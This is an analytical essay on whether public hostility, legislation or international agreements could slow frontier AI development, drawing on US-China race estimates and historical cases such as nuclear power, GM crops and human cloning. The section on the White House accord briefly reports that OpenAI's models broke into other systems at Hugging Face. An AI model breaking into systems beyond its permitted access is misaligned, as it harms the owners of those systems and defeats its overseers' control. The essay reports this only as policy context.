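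A fixed wait would slow developers only a little now, but it would slow them much more if AI models began improving themselves very quickly, which is the danger Amodei wants to prevent. Suppose the new model could build its successor in one month and the older model was only a third as fast. Building the successor with the older model would take three months.

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the wait, with an exemption for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and suspended new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control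 should be illegal.

The outline depends heavily on whoever checks the companies. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. The outline would also keep existing liability law and let states pass stricter rules, so it would be hard to use it to avoid other regulation.

### The White House accord

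President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They agreed to set up internal safety controls and a team to check them, use an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

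The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting |

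The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish and doesn't limit compute or training, so a company could meet every deadline without delaying a model.

### Public anger or expert fear?

Fear among experts explains the proposals to slow training better than public anger does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the change of mood inside the companies to the unsettling jump in capabilities in summer 2026. The accord also calls for companies to keep models from breaking into other systems, a few months after OpenAI's models did so at Hugging Face.

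Public anger has more to do with the legislation on data centers, but anger and expert warnings can reinforce each other. Sanders's moratorium bill quotes Amodei on the loss of office jobs and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on human extinction, then sets conditions about electricity bills and union jobs. Public opinion also makes it safer for politicians to listen to experts. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode published after the election, Wiblin says four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

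Critics suspect a third motive, regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in September that they could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him arguing that their companies already dominate the frontier and want rules that would also police weaker competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require.

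Anthropic's six-week delay supports Sacks's point that a company can slow down by itself. But while a company can withstand a short delay, one that waits much longer may lose customers to competitors that don't. The charge of regulatory capture is also weaker against rules that exempt small companies, as Obernolte and Trahan's draft does for those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. A growing competitor would still face new costs once its revenue reached that threshold.

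### How hostility gets lost on the way to law

Voters' complaints about data centers often lead to bills that would barely affect frontier training. Soon after the election, at least a dozen Democrats in Congress proposed or endorsed bans on data centers on public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Such a ban would stop developers from using public land to avoid local opposition, but they could still build on private land. In April, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, promised to protect people from rising electricity costs and said in the same speech that he wanted American companies to keep leading the world in AI, according to Barron's *Minority Leader Jeffries* (2026).

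Several large companies promised in March to pay for their own power, which may satisfy voters who worry about their bills. In September, the House prepared to vote on protecting residents from data center costs, while no vote on AI rules was expected, according to St. George (2026), *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. House Democrats overwhelmingly backed the Ratepayer Protection Act, though it would only have required state regulators to consider new standards. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the bill a "fraud" and rallied his party to kill it, according to Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*.

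The permitting law that Trump signed on December 3 is a bigger setback for opponents. It requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they use or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. In return, the law gives opponents less time to sue on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Several Democrats sponsored it. Complaints about electricity bills helped pass a law that could increase the supply of compute.

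Stronger bills would be hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need the votes of four Republican senators to reach the 60 that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree about who should write the bills, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work.

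Companies with different goals have spent heavily to influence who writes these laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main groups.

| Group | Main backers | Spending | Winning candidates for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for stricter rules | Anthropic and AI safety advocates | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
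| Leading the Future, for lighter rules | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is, because many of its candidates had safe seats. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost a House primary even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. The result frightened supporters of regulation, but it isn't proof that the industry's money beat Bores, since his side had more money. After the primary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, canceled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future when OpenAI employees objected.

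The industry's spending had less effect in November, when voters were angrier. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, according to *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News). By late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). But the industry can block a law without a majority in Congress if it has the support of 41 senators or the president.

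### What could change the votes

A disaster could change them fastest. Wiblin thinks that the break-in at Hugging Face and one researcher's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and that overriding a veto would take another event at least as shocking. That event could be a cyberattack that shuts down services people use every day or, at the extreme, a pandemic caused by AI. Wiblin expects an angry public to want limits on training for their own sake and to rally around a simple demand to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar already have a bill that Congress could take up in the weeks after a disaster.

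A disaster could also persuade the president to impose limits, perhaps before Congress acted. The government can restrict a release quickly, as it did in 2026 when export controls held up Anthropic's models, but a ban on training inside the United States might need a new law.

Even without a disaster, Congress can add modest measures to bills that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defense bill. Wiblin thinks large majorities might support better protection against the theft of models, and perhaps mandatory incident reports. Congressional committees can also make executives testify about their unreleased models, which might turn a private fear among researchers into a public one. States may act sooner than Congress, and Wiblin wants California to set limits while Washington is deadlocked.

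The 2028 election could remove the threat of a veto. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia senator whom some Democrats see as a presidential candidate, used his victory speech to attack technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause extinction. But a new president won't take office until January 2029, ten months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. A bill to limit training would also probably still need 60 votes in the Senate.

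## Would competing firms and states cancel out a slowdown?

If a backlash stopped one American developer, its American competitors would probably reach AGI almost as soon as it would have. If it stopped all of them, Chinese developers could eventually take the lead, but the halt would slow them too, because they depend on American chips and learn from American models. A long halt in the United States alone might delay AGI by about a year, but probably not by decades.

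### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep building more capable AI or to stop. The numbers show how much each values the result, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

| | B continues | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A stops | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both continue even though both would prefer that both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If hostile voters force only A to stop, B takes the lead and somebody still builds AGI.

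The table leaves out time. If A is ahead when it stops, the world has to wait for B to catch up, so

delay to AGI = the length of A's halt or B's lag behind A, whichever is shorter

If A halts for two years and B is seven months behind, AGI arrives seven months late.

The argument that competitors would cancel out a slowdown assumes that they are close behind, have the resources to continue and face no similar hostility. These assumptions roughly hold when a boycott or a wave of resignations hits a single American company. OpenAI, Google and Meta all rank between Anthropic's leading model and the best Chinese one on a broad index of model capabilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But a national law would restrict all the American companies at once, leaving Chinese companies as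 the closest competitors.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 disagree about whether China is closing the AI gap with the US. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best downloadable Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In the spring, US government testers found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to the Associated Press's *China Closes the Technology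 Gap With the US* (2026).

The smallest estimate of the American lead comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which found in October that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 out of 100 on a test called LiveBench, only 3% below the best American model's 83.4 (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). When models get most of a test right, though, a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in ability. On the Artificial Analysis index, the American lead later in the autumn was 65 points to 47, although a recent change in method had lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

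All these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Most of this evidence is consistent with China being six to nine months behind, which is close enough for the race argument to matter.

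### Chips, power and copying

Chinese developers have little spare compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.

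China can't soon make up the difference with its own chips. Huawei, its leading chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but Epoch AI estimates they will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

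China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has plenty to spare, which makes it easier to run inefficient chips. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap power cannot compensate for missing chips, so an American slowdown would not help China turn its electricity into more capable models.

American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million gaming graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers bring in others, which made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Companies also rent chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training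 data on hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

The United States has begun to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the developer Zhipu has already postponed releases because it has less access to chips. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all foreign compute. The rule is too new to judge, but earlier enforcement had some effect. When Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers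 from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Chinese developers also save compute through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that a 16-fold shortage of compute should put China about 13 months behind and that distillation makes up about half of that lag, though the evidence for the second figure is thin. ChinaTalk, which also counts published research, stolen secrets and cheaper second-hand training data, estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans.

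Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around the defenses.

### If American developers slowed down

If all American developers halted for two years from January 2027, Chinese developers could keep copying until they matched the last American models, perhaps that autumn, but would then have nobody to copy. If their own resources kept them 13–14 months behind where the Americans would otherwise have been, AGI would arrive 13–14 months late, about twice the delay implied by the present gap.

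The delay would be longer if chip controls made China's compute grow more slowly than American compute would have, and shorter if chips and researchers moved to China. American customers now quickly buy any chip that doesn't go to China, but during a halt Nvidia would need other buyers and would presumably lobby harder to sell to China. Researchers might move too. Qian cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did, but they would have less reason to stay if their work became illegal.

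A partial slowdown would shorten the United States' lead less than people tend to expect, because each further gain in capability takes several times more compute. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, opponents who somehow took away half of American developers' compute would shorten the lead by about three months. The 4% shortfall that Rystad expects by the end of 2029 if the state pauses last another year would shorten it by about six days.

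A law that delayed only model releases might not change the gap between American and Chinese AI. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to copy it. mtslive's *America First* points out that people who warn that China will overtake the United States sometimes also say that China's progress comes from copying. If it does, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones without a treaty.

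Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, seems to share this view of copying. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news report relayed in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Zhang thought that copying Claude could let ByteDance catch up but would hardly ever let it get ahead.

But Chinese companies also do original research. DeepSeek has made important discoveries about running models efficiently, and a company that lost its source of answers might put more effort into its own research. Ideas also spread without access to a model. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The estimate of 13–14 months could therefore be wrong by many months in either direction.

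### Building in other countries

American developers could also respond to hostility by building abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the profitability of a 100-megawatt AI data center over 12 years in ten countries. The model includes the cost of chips, construction, power and taxes, and the time each country takes to get the chips running.

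| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

In this model, delay reduces a data center's value more than any other cost that governments control. A one-year delay takes about $550 million off the value of a $10 billion American data center, while doubling the price of electricity would take off $441 million and removing typical state tax breaks would take off $338 million. The United States ranks second, after the UAE, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well.

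A developer who expected a long pause would therefore have a reason to leave. But a one-year delay costs only about 5.5% of the data center's value, so a developer who expected a short pause might wait, and that year would still be lost to AI development. The times in the table also leave out finding land and getting permission to use it, which is when local opponents have the most influence.

Other countries would struggle to replace the United States quickly. The 58 GW of data centers under construction in the United States would use about 510 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if they ran continuously, while all the Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic.

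Governments in the Gulf can override local opposition, but they can't guarantee the security of data centers. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain on March 7, 2026. A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the region's technology companies in a video that showed OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. In the Carnegie model, a short war would put the UAE slightly behind the United States, and a long one would drop it to sixth place.

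Southeast Asia is safer and may now have room, because the November rule has left data centers there with spare capacity that they used to rent to Chinese companies and that an American developer could use. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their electricity use, but many developers went across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. Singapore lifted the pause in 2022 and approved the first few new projects in 2023. The pause moved construction a short distance without preventing it, much as a county moratorium does in the United States.

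A company that builds abroad is still subject to American law. The US government controls exports of advanced chips, so a hostile Congress could stop a company from sending them to a foreign site, as the Sanders moratorium bill proposes.

### Building in orbit

Data centers in orbit would not need county zoning approval, and solar panels there can work almost around the clock. In November 2025 Google announced that it would launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers.

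Orbital data centers are unlikely to replace many canceled ones on the ground before the 2030s. A 1 GW data center would need about three square kilometers of solar panels at 25% efficiency, plus large radiators, because a satellite can only lose heat by radiating it. Google estimated that launch costs would be comparable to the cost of power on the ground only once launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s. Repairs would be hard, and the chips would be out of date within a few years. American companies would also need federal licenses to launch and operate the satellites, so a national ban could still stop them, although they would avoid local opposition.

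### How governments protect developers

Governments that want to win the AI race can shield developers from local opposition. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers. The Energy Department then offered four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Developers don't need county approval to build on such sites, but they must still comply with environmental law, as the suspended project near Boulder City shows.

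Emergency powers have so far helped mainly with electricity. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and the Energy Department has since used emergency orders to keep old coal plants running. These orders add power to the grid but don't give developers zoning permits. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to move data centers to the front of the queue for transformers, though this might make people living near the data centers angrier.

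Defense contracts help AI companies more politically than financially. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic now earns $200 million in about a day. But a company that supplies the military can describe opposition to its data centers as a threat to national security.

China relies more on public money. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry and other parts of the AI supply chain since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Its officials can also direct capital to projects and overrule local objections. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect AI data centers first. An American president can't order most utilities to do that, and governors elected on promises to halt data centers will resist federal efforts to help the projects.

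### The race as an argument against pauses

American officials regularly cite China when they oppose restrictions. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, he argued that it showed the country could not risk slowing AI down with too much regulation. Senator Fetterman made a similar case against the data center moratorium.

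80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. Selling chips to China is an odd policy if every month counts, because chips are China's biggest shortage.

The argument also has no clear stopping point. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make a slowdown safe, and none had a clear answer. Dario Amodei, whose plan includes waiting periods for new models, does set a limit in principle. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and wants to make the lead as large as possible first. Anthropic has also called for tighter chip controls and less copying so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. Such a policy could make a later pause safer, but a government that treats every gain as essential to its security may never decide it is far enough ahead to stop.

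### Could everyone slow down together?

The race argument weakens if hostility appears in several countries at once, and hostility has already appeared in Europe. In 2022, after protests against a huge data center Meta planned at Zeewolde, the Dutch government paused permits for the largest data centers for nine months. Meta dropped the project.

In China, official fear is more likely than public protest to slow development. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the country's political security, for example by spreading deepfake rumors on a massive scale. Klee had expected fear for political security to lead China to restrict AI. So far Chen seems mostly concerned about hostile users, and the government could respond by censoring models without limiting their training.

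The assumed payoffs may also be wrong. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the two countries have different goals and that China is more focused on making its own chips, cutting costs and building AI into physical machines. If China's leaders care less about reaching AGI first, they lose less by stopping.

Fear of losing control would change the game more. Suppose both sides came to believe that whoever won the race might be unable to control the result, and the value of continuing alone fell from 4 to 2. Each would then prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop, because stopping together is worth 3, but would otherwise continue. A treaty with inspections could solve the problem by giving each side reason to trust the other.

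Some companies already want rules that bind their competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported some kind of slowdown, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), although neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems willing to impose one. Under a binding American law, none of these companies would lose customers to a less cautious American competitor. Chinese companies would still be free to continue unless Beijing imposed a slowdown too.

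An agreement would be easier to check than many people assume, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and the largest data centers are visible from space. Inspectors would have more trouble finding smuggled chips or training methods that need less compute, but they wouldn't have to catch every violation immediately. If inspectors took three months to notice that China had secretly resumed training, China would have gained about three months, less than half its average lag.

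The United States can also slow China without its consent by restricting chips. The restrictions make an American slowdown less risky, but they encourage China to build its own chip supply and may make it less willing to negotiate. Washington will have less to offer or withhold once Huawei can match American chips, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030.

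## Has public hostility held back other technologies?

Public hostility has held back several technologies for decades, but most of them were also expensive, slow to improve or easy to do without. When a technology improved quickly and earned a lot of money, opponents won local bans while the industry grew elsewhere. Frontier AI is more like the technologies that kept growing.

### Nuclear power

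Opponents of nuclear power feared accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. The US movement began well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, where Klee's account starts. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and local groups like theirs grew into national organizations. They never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build.

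Researchers disagree about how much the Three Mile Island accident mattered. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, compared the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and estimated that without the accident it would have about 200 more reactors. It now has fewer than 100. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident, which gives the estimate some support. But the method counts everything that changed only in the United States after 1979 as an effect of the accident. They also estimate that nuclear plants could have supplied about 94% of the country's electricity, which is hard to believe because France embraced nuclear power and gets only about 70% of its electricity from it.

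Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, put more weight on ordinary economics. About 40% of all reactor cancellations came before 1979, and utilities never finished a reactor ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had slowed from about 7% a year to about 3%. Utilities usually want 15–20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20%, which made it extremely expensive to finance a plant that takes years to build.

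The effects of cost and hostility are hard to separate, because hostility can raise costs through regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. It attributed about 30% of the increase directly to safety inspections and similar interruptions on site. Falling productivity and a new design explain much of the rest, though the new design was partly meant to improve safety. The building is only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the share could be different for a whole plant. The Institute for Progress attributes more of the rise in plant costs to regulation, arguing that regulation forced plants to use more engineers and managers.

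Even without public hostility, economics would probably have stopped most new American reactor orders in the 1980s. Hostility then made it harder for the industry to recover. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that builders usually cut costs by building more, and American builders lost that chance. The industry may be recovering now, partly because of AI. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, according to AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*.

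The United States gave up little money by turning away from nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that if rules had kept reactors cheap, replacing coal with nuclear power for another fifth of the country's electricity would save about $16 billion a year, or 4% of electricity sales. Replacing natural gas would save almost nothing. The larger loss was in health, because pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead causes thousands of early deaths a year. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) notes that the United States has competitive alternatives and, unlike France, no national security reason to build reactors.

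Germany is a clearer case of hostility because it closed plants that were already running. Its reactors supplied about 140 terawatt-hours in 2010, more than a fifth of the country's electricity. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government quickly shut eight of the 17 reactors, and the last three closed in April 2023. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) found that coal plants and imports mostly replaced the output lost in the early closures, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. Cost may help explain why nobody had started building a reactor in Germany since 1982, but it can't explain the closures, because existing reactors are cheap to run.

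Nuclear power's competitors also used the public's fear of it. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more votes against nuclear power in the US Congress. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against it more often. The number of reactors also grew much more slowly after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies, but this is weaker evidence because the reactors due to open in the late 1980s were ordered long before the disaster. Publishers and musicians compete with AI to some extent, but no industry as rich as oil and coal would clearly gain from stopping it.

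### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Many Europeans thought genetically modified (GM) crops might harm health and wildlife and would give companies such as Monsanto too much control over farming. From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM products for more than five years. It then resumed approvals, mostly for imports. Since 2015 member states have been free to ban GM cultivation, and more than half have. European farmers can grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is grown in Spain.

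The restraint has lasted almost 30 years. GM varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize in the United States and less than 1% in the EU. But this comparison overstates the effect of the restraint, because many European farms don't have the pests that GM maize resists. In Spain, GM maize peaked at about 30% of the crop in 2013. If farmers across the EU had matched Spain's share, they would have planted roughly 3 million hectares of GM maize that year instead of about 150,000.

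Cost explains little of this gap. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops raised farmers' profits by 68% on average. The gains were larger in poor countries, but Spanish farmers kept paying extra for GM seed.

The EU still imports about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year to feed animals, and most of it is GM. Farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares of GM crops. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Even European restraint is weakening. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for plants made with some newer gene-editing methods.

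### Human cloning

There is no confirmed case of a cloned person, almost 30 years after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. People objected that human cloning would turn children into products and endanger them. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within weeks of the announcement, and dozens of countries banned it. Congress never passed a ban because its members disagreed about cloning embryos for research.

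Some people in the technology industry expected objections to human cloning to fade. *The myth of technological inevitability* describes how WIRED magazine argued between 1997 and 2002 that human cloning was the future. In one essay, Microsoft's chief technology officer called the fear of clones a form of racism. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic modification of people, even though they never explicitly agreed not to and might have gained an advantage over other countries. A court in China sent a scientist to prison after he edited the genes of embryos that became babies.

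Cloning is the best historical support for Miller's view that stigma can do more than law. But technical failure also held back human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to get two live babies. A doctor who tried to clone people would expect many miscarriages.

Nobody knows how many children would be cloned without the stigma, but it would probably be few, because most infertile couples have other ways to have a child. Pet cloning is a rough comparison. It is legal in the United States and meets much less hostility, yet it has remained a small business that charges about $50,000 for a dog.

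### Supersonic airliners

Opponents of supersonic airliners objected mainly to the sonic boom. In 1964 the US government made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see how residents would react, and about a quarter said they could never learn to live with them. Campaigners also warned of airport noise and damage to the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered its repeal.

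Airlines had reserved more than 100 of the Boeing planes, and none flew. They had also taken options on about 70 Concordes, the British-French rival, but only 14 entered service. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, since airlines could drop an option cheaply.

Supersonic airliners failed mostly because of cost. Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74. The Soviet Union had no protest movement to contend with and a huge territory over which to fly its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, yet the plane carried passengers for only about seven months. Public hostility did close the overland routes that might have helped a better design make money later.

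### Where hostility failed or faded

In vitro fertilization (IVF) grew despite being refused public funding. Britain's Medical Research Council declined to pay for Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work in 1971, so they relied on private money. After the first IVF baby was born healthy in 1978, a Gallup poll found that 60% of Americans approved of the procedure. The US government withheld research money, but clinics could fund themselves from patients' fees. More than 10 million children have now been born through IVF. When a court ruling made clinics in Alabama stop treatment in 2024, the state's conservative legislature responded within three weeks by passing a law to protect them.

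In 1974, scientists themselves called for a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They lifted the halt about seven months later, at the Asilomar conference in California, by agreeing on containment rules that were stricter for riskier work. Cambridge, Massachusetts, then stopped some research at Harvard and MIT for several months, but later became a center of biotechnology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits Asilomar with allowing decades of research without a documented public health incident. Hostility faded partly because the feared accidents didn't happen, and by 1982 companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria.

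Much of the opposition to fracking, which uses high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas from rock, is about water, noise and traffic, as it is with data centers. France banned fracking in 2011, and New York decided to do so in 2014. But neighboring Pennsylvania, which has the same gas-bearing rock, now produces about a fifth of US natural gas, and New York buys much of its gas from there. Voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking in 2014, and the state legislature overrode them six months later. Grace lists fracking among the technologies that caution has slowed, which is true of France and New York, but shale now supplies more than three-quarters of US natural gas.

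### The cases people forget

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has argued that people do not control the path of technology. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people have steered it before. Germany's nuclear phase-out and Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops show that Mechanize's claim is too strong. But we can't tell from such famous cases how often restraint works, because they aren't a representative sample.

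The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate restraint because they forget technologies nobody built. Few remember that the physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, many of which need more study.

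Failed opposition is also easy to forget, since few people now think of IVF as something governments might have stopped. Without a matching list of failures, Maas's list can't show how often opposition succeeds. Some of his cases have other explanations. Maas says electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early 1900s because buyers thought gasoline cars were more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range. He acknowledges that motives are often hard to separate and that some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic quarrels.

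AI Impacts uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Besides nuclear power, it has studied two cases:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion. Scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
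- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethical rules make such trials rare.

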